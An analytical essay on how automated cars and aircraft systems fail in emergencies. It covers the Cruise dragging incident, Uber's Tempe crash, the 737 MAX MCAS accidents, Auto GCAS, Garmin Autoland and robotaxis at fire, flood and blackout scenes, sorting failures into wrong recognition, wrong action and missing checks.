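In the Copenhagen trial, a wrong flag took a moment of a dispatcher's attention. An automated car or aircraft system acts on its own reading of a situation, so a wrong reading can injure people within seconds. Three well-documented accidents show three kinds of failure. The system may misclassify the situation (wrong recognition), classify it correctly but follow a rule that prescribes a harmful action (wrong action), or act without checking whether the action is having the expected effect (missing check). One accident can involve all three, and each failure needs a different fix.

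### Cruise, San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman started crossing the road on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi, which ran over her and stopped. The taxi then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

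Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and Cruise (2024) released the firm's analysis with parts blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined it with a law firm's report on the company's conduct to make a single timeline. The main events were these:

| Seconds before (−) or after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The taxi detects the woman and starts tracking her |
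| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the taxi's lane while it speeds up from about 5 to 13 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The taxi starts to lose track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer away |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off again |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

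The taxi identified the woman and the Nissan correctly until the Nissan hit her. Its software predicted whether either would enter the taxi's path, but didn't consider that they might hit each other. Exponent's figures suggest that the taxi could have avoided her if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, although Exponent says it may not have been able to. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have stopped in time if it had begun braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, and the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that deadline. A human driver would probably have been too slow, since people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car then needs more than a second to stop. Cruise dropped Exponent's "may" in its summary of the findings and said that the taxi "unavoidably struck her".

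The dragging had a different cause. The taxi's software locates a collision by looking up its last estimate of the object's position. Just before impact, the lidar (which measures distance with laser light) could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car. It was also less certain that she was a person, but this made no difference because it treated anything smaller than a vehicle as a person after a collision.

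The taxi was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision of this kind and to pull over in the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map misplaced the edge of the lane, so it drove off to find a better place to stop. With a correct map, it would probably have stayed where it was despite misclassifying the collision.

There was plenty of contrary evidence. One camera could see her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. A wheel was slipping against her body. Koopman reports that remote staff had connected to the taxi within five seconds of the collision and could see and hear what had happened, but it was already moving. It stopped only because its wheels were turning at different speeds. According to Luu, a software engineer who published notes on the law firm's report, the taxi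 misdiagnosed this as a faulty wheel-speed sensor. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

### Why the taxi should have stayed put

A stopped car blocks traffic and another vehicle may run into it, so pulling over is often sensible. After hitting a person, the car has to weigh that risk against the chance that the person is underneath. Let *p* be that chance, *h* the chance that moving would then cause serious further injury, and *r* the chance of a serious second crash that moving would prevent. If the two injuries are about equally bad, the car should stay where it is when

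p × h > r

If *h* is 0.8 and *r* is 1 in 500 (both invented figures), the car should stay put unless the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 400. A car that has just hit a person and hasn't located them can't put the chance anywhere near that low. On a fast, dark motorway, *r* might be 1 in 20, which would raise the threshold to about 1 in 16, so staying put isn't the right default on every road.

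Another reason to wait is that a car can still pull over after 30 seconds, but it can't undo dragging somebody. Koopman advises that a car shouldn't move after a collision until it knows where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath. He suspects that bad publicity about Cruise's taxis stopping and blocking streets influenced the company's engineers.

An outcome model would have helped only if it had included uncertainty about where the woman was. With "side impact" entered as certain, the model would have set *p* to zero and the vehicle would still have driven off.

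In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes the company in the closing summary of its investigation, *ODI Resume* (2025), as saying that with the update the taxi "would have remained stationary". This is plausible, but it is the company's own claim, and Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed the case in January 2025.

### Uber, Tempe, 2018

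On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, and there was no pedestrian crossing at that point. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the software made of the woman as the car approached at about 44 mph:

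| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Driving along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
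| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never classified her as one. It predicted an object's path from its category, assuming that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. To predict that she would cross, it would have had to classify her as a pedestrian for long enough to measure her speed.

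Every time the classification changed, the software also discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one. But the measurements the car had already made showed her moving steadily towards its lane. Projecting that path forward would probably have predicted the collision, even without identifying what she was.

### The one-second delay

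The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to steer around the pedestrian. It then took no action for one second. Uber's engineers had introduced this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

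The concern about needless braking was reasonable. In the 18 months before the accident, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of the 25 followed needless braking, but a car that often brakes hard for no reason would be hit from behind more often.

The car's response after the delay is harder to defend. If the permitted amount of braking could still prevent the collision, the car would brake that hard. If it couldn't, the car would sound an alert and slow down gently. The software therefore braked least in the worst emergencies, instead of braking hard so that the car would hit the person at a lower speed.

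A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much this mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph) and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. The hardest braking Uber allowed was 7 metres per second squared. If the car had braked that hard at once, its speed *v* at impact would have been given by

v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3

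which makes *v* about 7.8 metres per second, or 17 mph. The car actually hit her at 39 mph.

However, Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so it took over a second to reach full strength. With that limit in place, removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because the car would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph. After the accident, the engineers quadrupled the limit.

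An explicit outcome model could have helped in that last second, because it would have scored a collision at 17 mph better than one at 39 mph. It would have done little good earlier, because the software was already predicting where objects would go and planning around them. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it had a plan to pass to her right, which failed because it relied on her standing still.

A simpler system would probably have done better. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which recognises an obstacle and brakes without any elaborate comparison of plans. Uber had arranged for this system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. It began braking only 1.4 seconds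 before the original moment of impact, but slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a test track, using a motorised dummy with a bicycle.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight control software called MCAS. If the nose was pointing too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Boeing added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

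On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, found that a faulty sensor had been reporting too high an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Their *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) states that this sensor was the only source of data for MCAS, an automated system that pushes the plane's nose down. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. MCAS again forced the nose down repeatedly while alarms went off throughout the cockpit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions on Boeing 737* (2019).

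MCAS treated the high reading as a sign that the nose was too high, and lowered it. This would have been reasonable if the reading had been correct. But MCAS didn't check the reading against the aircraft's other angle-of-attack sensor, or treat the pilots' repeated attempts to raise the nose as evidence that the sensor might be wrong. The pilots could stop MCAS with the switches that adjust the stabiliser, but according to *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents*, it started again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

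According to AirInsight's summary of the Indonesian findings, Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a fault within three seconds and could control each MCAS movement with the control column alone. ThePrint adds that Boeing allowed pilots one second before that to recognise the problem. The table compares these assumptions with what happened on the Lion Air aircraft.

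| | Time |
|---|---|
| Assumed: recognise the fault | 1 second |
| Assumed: respond correctly | 3 more seconds |
| Actual: counter MCAS with the switches, both crews | About 8 seconds |
| Actual: stop MCAS altogether, crew on the previous day | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Actual: stop MCAS altogether, crew that crashed | Never |

The eight-second figure comes from NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*, and the others come from ThePrint. Creedy reports that Boeing's simulator tests had not included repeated MCAS activations or the full stabiliser movement the system could command. Boeing's engineers considered whether repeated activations called for a redesign, but decided that pilots would cope.

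Boeing was in effect counting on recognition. James Albright, a pilot who analyses the accident on Code7700, explains that the company expected crews to treat an MCAS fault like any other stabiliser problem and carry out the procedure they already knew. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting recognition were barely met. Nobody had told the Lion Air pilots that MCAS existed, so they had never practised handling it, and the cues were mixed with warnings about other things. Aerospace America quotes the NTSB's conclusion that the combination of alerts "did not trigger the accident pilots to immediately perform" the right procedure.

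An outcome model would have helped only if it allowed for a faulty sensor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the nose really rises too high on one flight in a million, and that the sensor sticks at a high reading on one flight in 100,000. Ten out of every 11 high readings are then false. If a second sensor, which misses only one real problem in 1,000, reads normal, the chance that the nose is too high falls to about 1 in 10,000, so pushing it down would very likely be a mistake. A system whose model treated the first reading as fact would push the nose down anyway, as MCAS did. A simple rule to do nothing when the sensors disagree would give most of the benefit without any model.

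### Comparing the three cases

One way to separate the failures is to imagine repairing one at a time and ask whether the accident would still have happened.

| | Cruise (the dragging) | Uber | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine sensed | An impact, and part of a leg beside the car | An object moving across the road | A high angle of attack |
| What it inferred | Side impact | Vehicle, bicycle or unknown object that wasn't crossing | Nose too high |
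| What it did | Pulled over | Kept going, waited a second, then planned to slow gently | Pushed the nose down, repeatedly |
| Result of correct recognition | No dragging | Probably no collision | No false activations |
| Result of a better action for the category | No dragging | A slower collision | No clear change, since the action suited the category |
| Result of a check on the action | Less dragging | Probably no collision, if the check had started early enough | Probably a controllable aircraft |

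Wrong recognition appears in all three columns, but the cases differ in what else was wrong. Cruise's rule for side impacts was also bad, because it let a car drive away from an injured person whose position it couldn't confirm. MCAS's response would have been sensible if the nose really had been too high, but its main flaw was that it didn't check the result. A nose-down push should quickly reduce the angle of attack. If the reading stays high after several pushes, either the push isn't working or the reading is false, and both are reasons to stop.

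Uber's software needed a check on its predictions. It predicted that the woman would stay still or move along the road, and she did neither. Klein's fire captain took a similar mismatch as a warning before the floor collapsed, but the software couldn't detect this one because it discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

Both systems also misjudged how much time they had. The taxi started moving again after a twentieth of a second, though it could have waited for minutes, while Uber's car waited for one of the last 1.2 seconds before the crash. Making both systems faster, or both more deliberate, would have made one of them worse. The taxi needed to pause after it had stopped, when waiting was fairly safe, and the Uber car needed to start braking while it was still assessing the situation.

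In the Uber and Boeing cases, the designers also left the hardest part of the assessment to a person and assumed that person would recognize the problem quickly. Uber expected its operator to spot the hazard and take over within a second, without an alert. Boeing expected its pilots to identify one fault among many alarms.

### The case that these were ordinary failures

Someone could reasonably object that these accidents provide little evidence about recognition or deliberation. Sensors fail, maps contain mistakes, and companies skip precautions. On this view, competent engineers under good managers would have found the faults before anyone died.

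The Uber report strongly supports this view. NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been streaming a video on her phone and looked away from the road from about six seconds before impact until one second before. NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, the state's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had reported people crossing away from the marked crossings, but the software still did not account for this. In a mailing-list comment titled *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, PBL argues that any proper process for identifying hazards would have caught the problem.

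The Lion Air crash had many causes too. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, describes the nine contributing factors in the official report, none of which would have been enough without the others. The airline hadn't fixed the fault after the previous flight, and NDTV reports that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says that Boeing rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS. Koopman thinks Cruise removed human safety drivers from its cars too early, and that one of them could have prevented the dragging.

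Uber and Cruise repaired their systems without having to replace recognition with a full comparison of options. Uber's engineers changed the software to keep the record of an object's movements when its classification changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, remove the one-second delay and let the car brake to reduce the force of a collision. In their simulation of the accident, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and the car stopped in time. They also reported no increase in false alarms, though by then they were testing on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, not 45. Cruise changed what its cars do after a collision.

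I find this objection mostly convincing as an explanation of why such faults reached the public. The distinction between kinds of failure is still useful, because an engineer can't tell from "improve the safety culture" whether to work on the classifier, the response or the check. But the objection does weaken the argument that these accidents show machines that act on recognition are dangerous and should deliberate more. Better sensing and a few better rules might have been enough in every case.

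### What single accidents cannot establish

Accident reports are weak evidence of what would have happened if a machine had been built differently. Uber's engineers wrote their new software after the accident, so they knew exactly what it had to detect when they ran the simulation. Exponent worked for Cruise, used data that Cruise supplied, and was not asked to review the company's overall safety. Koopman recommends assuming that the published reports show the company in the best possible light.

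The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They also took about twice as long to respond as Boeing had assumed, but they landed safely. So the faulty sensor and MCAS didn't make a crash inevitable, and investigators who had seen only one of the two flights could have drawn the wrong lesson.

The largest gap is in the cases that nobody investigates. NHTSA examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, of which five ended in a collision and three in an injury. Those figures don't show how often the software located an impact correctly, or how often pulling over kept a stopped taxi from being hit. Uber's delay before braking may likewise have kept the test cars from braking hard in front of other traffic on many occasions when nothing was wrong, but nobody can weigh those occasions against a death using only a report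 on that death.

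## Operating records of automated systems in real emergencies

Operators sometimes count the emergencies that ended well. One of the clearest counts covers a US Air Force system that pulls fighter jets out of dives.

### Pulling up at the last moment

Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that 75 per cent of F-16 pilots who die in crashes have flown a working aircraft into the ground. This can happen when a pilot passes out in a hard turn, loses track of which way is up, or concentrates on a target for too long.

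The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, projects the aircraft's flight path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path meets the ground, the system waits until the last moment a pilot could still act, then pulls the aircraft up. Defence Blog reports that the pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override the system.

Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. A system that pulled up early would spoil their attacks, and they might switch it off. Air Combat Command's rules therefore require the system to activate only when a collision would otherwise happen.

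Waiting that long is possible because the physics is simple. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second, and the pull-up bends its path with a net acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. The path is then part of a circle with a radius of 250² / 40, or about 1,560 metres. Before levelling out, the aircraft loses

1,560 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 metres

It is sinking at 125 metres per second, so it drops another 125 metres with each second of delay. A computer can repeat this calculation many times a second, using quantities it can measure or look up.

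Auto GCAS has only one action and, like a fire commander, checks by prediction whether it would still work. A commander orders an action once it passes that check, whereas Auto GCAS waits until its action is about to fail it.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Its higher figure may simply include a more recent save.

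Counting a save assumes that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, and here that assumption is usually well supported. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a trainee who had passed out when the system pulled his F-16 up. A distracted pilot might have looked up half a second later and recovered alone, but the system activates so late that such cases are rare. The number of saves is weaker evidence of reliability, because it leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes needs other evidence.

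### The first emergency Autoland

Garmin Autoland, introduced in 2019, lands a small aircraft when the pilot can't. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air that had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator's account, quoted in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems switched on automatically when the cabin pressure fell below a safe level. Autoland chose an airport near Denver, flew there, made its own radio calls and landed with nobody hurt.

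The pilots were conscious throughout. Ryan, in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, reports that they left the system in control out of "conservative judgment". The headline is a little misleading, since the crew decided only to leave the system on.

Autoland's radio messages wrongly referred to pilot incapacitation, which misled early news reports. The mistake did no harm because landing soon is sensible after a loss of cabin pressure whether or not the pilots are conscious, and these pilots could have taken over. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian also misjudged its situation, but its response would have been safe only if its assessment had been correct.

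A good landing doesn't prove that Autoland chose the best route. A reader commenting on Ryan's article argues that Autoland flew an unpressurised aircraft over high mountains when there was lower ground to the west. This claim is unconfirmed, and the Federal Aviation Administration was still investigating when the article appeared. One successful landing is also very little evidence that the system is reliable.

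### Smoke, floods and police

Robotaxis encounter emergencies far more often, though usually ones involving other people. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi owned by Zoox, an Amazon company, came to a street where heavy smoke hid a fire scene. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox wrote, the car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it back out. Firefighters put out traffic cones only afterwards.

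Zoox filed the recall with NHTSA on 8 July and amended it on 16 July. The recall covered 105 vehicles whose software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox sent out new software on 15 July. It called this the only event of its kind in its experience, but didn't say how many smoky fires its cars had passed.

On 20 April 2026, an empty car operated by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, which The Next Web (2026) places in San Antonio. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The car had already detected the danger and should have stopped, so better perception alone would not have helped.

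Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as a stopgap, kept them off fast roads when and where flooding was likely. Staff with a weather forecast therefore made the decision before a car had to. When heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November, Waymo had already tracked the storm and reduced its fleet, but The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* cites press reports of cars stuck in the water before the company paused the service.

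Waymo's cars also drove into closed motorway lanes. In a July recall report (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), the company said the car might fail to recognise a construction zone, give too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second problem is closer to poor deliberation than to poor recognition.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, all without a collision or injury. Another car drove onto the hard shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's motorways on 11 November, and that the company then stopped using motorways nationwide. Waymo recalled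 all 4,488 of its vehicles because of how they handled closed lanes, and a second time because they didn't always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. At the end of November it had no remedy for the second fault.

A car has to distinguish a school bus from an ambulance, because it should stay stopped behind the first and get out of the way of the second. Making the cars stop more readily therefore wouldn't solve everything. In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off before the bus had turned off its flashing lights. The recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), also mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles.

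On 8 July, the day of Zoox's first filing, NHTSA (2026) wrote to robotaxi developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. The agency insisted that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". San Francisco's fire department alone answers about 507 calls on an average day, which supports this view.

### When every car asks at once

An unsure agent can also hand the decision to a person. A blackout tested this arrangement on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco.

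A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If it is unsure, it sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) described a traffic-light outage in a filing to the state's utilities commission. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had little trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

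Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on, and after the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The cars seem to have handled dark junctions fairly well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. The weak point was a shortage of people to settle the doubtful cases.

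A queue of this kind can fail suddenly. Suppose, with invented figures, that 800 cars share 20 remote workers and each request takes a worker one minute. If each car sends about one request an hour, about 13 arrive every minute, and the workers can answer 20. Now suppose a blackout triples the rate, so that each car sends a request after every 20 minutes of driving. Requests arrive faster than the workers can answer them, and the queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only 20 requests a minute. At that point, 400 cars are moving and the other 400 are blocking the road, each stopped for 20 minutes.

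Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. That may be enough when cars need help at different times for different reasons. In a blackout, many cars need help at once, so a company that staffs for average demand will have too few assistants.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that others got in the way of crews at two fires, including the one that caused the blackout. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline was meant for getting stuck cars moved, but it and the remote assistants were overloaded on the same evening.

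Suspending the service didn't clear the streets quickly either. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking new rides. At a hearing in March, Sam Cooper of Waymo accepted that the company "did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

To address the cause, Waymo now alerts its staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, and lets them mark a whole area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. One person's assessment of the blackout then replaces thousands of separate requests. But if that person marks the wrong area, every car in it will make the same mistake.

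Neither change would help much if the cars lost contact with the staff. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake, which could easily bring down the phone network. A car that may have to wait for a person to respond needs a rule for when nobody does, such as pulling over to the kerb after a minute instead of waiting in the junction.

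### Why the aircraft had the easier task

| | Auto GCAS | Autoland | Robotaxi near an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it must work out | Whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground | Whether to take over, and where to land | What has happened, which way is open, and whose signals to obey |
| How predictable the situation is | Very: known terrain and simple physics | Fairly: weather and other traffic vary | Poorly: people, smoke and water change quickly |
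| Safe default | Pull up | Land at a suitable airport | None that suits every scene |
| Effect of stopping | It can't stop | It can't stop in the air | Often safe, but may block an ambulance |

Auto GCAS checks for one danger and has one response. Like ACAS X, it works from a few measurable quantities. A robotaxi at a fire may have to interpret a firefighter's wave, guess how deep a puddle is and notice a hose across the road. Engineers gave the aircraft systems full control of tasks in which a fixed response works, so these records don't show that aircraft engineers are better at their jobs or that a fixed response is better than comparing options.

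Pulling up is also a good default because it is nearly always better than hitting the ground. Stopping is a less dependable default for a robotaxi. A stationary car is usually safer than a moving one, but stopping can harm people the car may have no information about, such as a patient waiting for help three streets away. Stopping out of traffic would be a better default, though the Cruise case shows that pulling over can be dangerous too.

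### What the records leave out

People are more likely to film a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance than one that pulls over correctly. The films can also mislead. In December 2025, a Waymo with passengers drove through a police standoff in Los Angeles. Good Morning America reports that officers hadn't yet closed the road and that the car didn't affect their tactics. In April 2026, a Waymo broke through police tape at a crime scene in London. The incident appears in a database of AI incidents, but OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Taxi Disrupts London Crime Scene During Testing* (2026) records that a human was driving.

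Crash reports have a similar problem. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one from March 2026, in which a Waymo had stopped at a stop sign in Los Angeles when it and an emergency vehicle collided. The report counts as a robotaxi crash with a first responder, but that doesn't mean the robotaxi was at fault.

Numbers can also change as people repeat them. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled in the blackout. Waymo's figure was 1,593 stops by at most 829 cars.

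Other errors make the record look too good. San Francisco found 42 incidents involving driverless cars on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but it warns that busy staff left many out. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four. Waymo at first claimed that its stoppage figures were confidential, and at the March hearing it still wouldn't say how long its cars had blocked traffic. The record therefore doesn't distinguish a two-minute stop from a forty-minute one.

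Counting only injuries would also miss much of the problem. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a police officer drove the car away within a minute and a half of arriving. An emergency official told CBS News that crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the car had affected any patient. But the delay could have mattered a great deal if no other crew had been close by, so delay is a better measure than whether anyone died.

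The largest gap in these records is the number of emergencies the cars encounter. The California Assembly Transportation Committee reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, which is a reasonable basis for a crash rate. Rivers mentions Waymo's claim to have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Neither figure measures how Waymo's cars behave near a fire engine. Those 11 mistakes at closed motorway lanes last autumn would be a failure rate of about one in 90 if the cars passed 1,000 closures, but about one in 9,000 if they passed 100,000. NHTSA's letter contains no count of failures or encounters.

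A fair rate would start from a list of all encounters, including those in which nothing went wrong. Fire and police dispatchers log the time and place of every call, and robotaxis log their position every second. Matching the two would show each time a car came within, say, 100 metres of a working crew. Reviewers who didn't know who was driving could then use the crew's cameras to judge whether the car entered a closed area and how many seconds it delayed the crew. They would need to do the same for human drivers at similar scenes, since people also block ambulances and drive into floods. They should separately count encounters in which a remote worker helped, because that help may not be available in a blackout.

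If robotaxis pass *n* emergency scenes without a failure, their true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is under one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, which is a manageable number. If robotaxis passed near the scenes of a tenth of the San Francisco fire department's calls, they would have 3,000 encounters in about two months.
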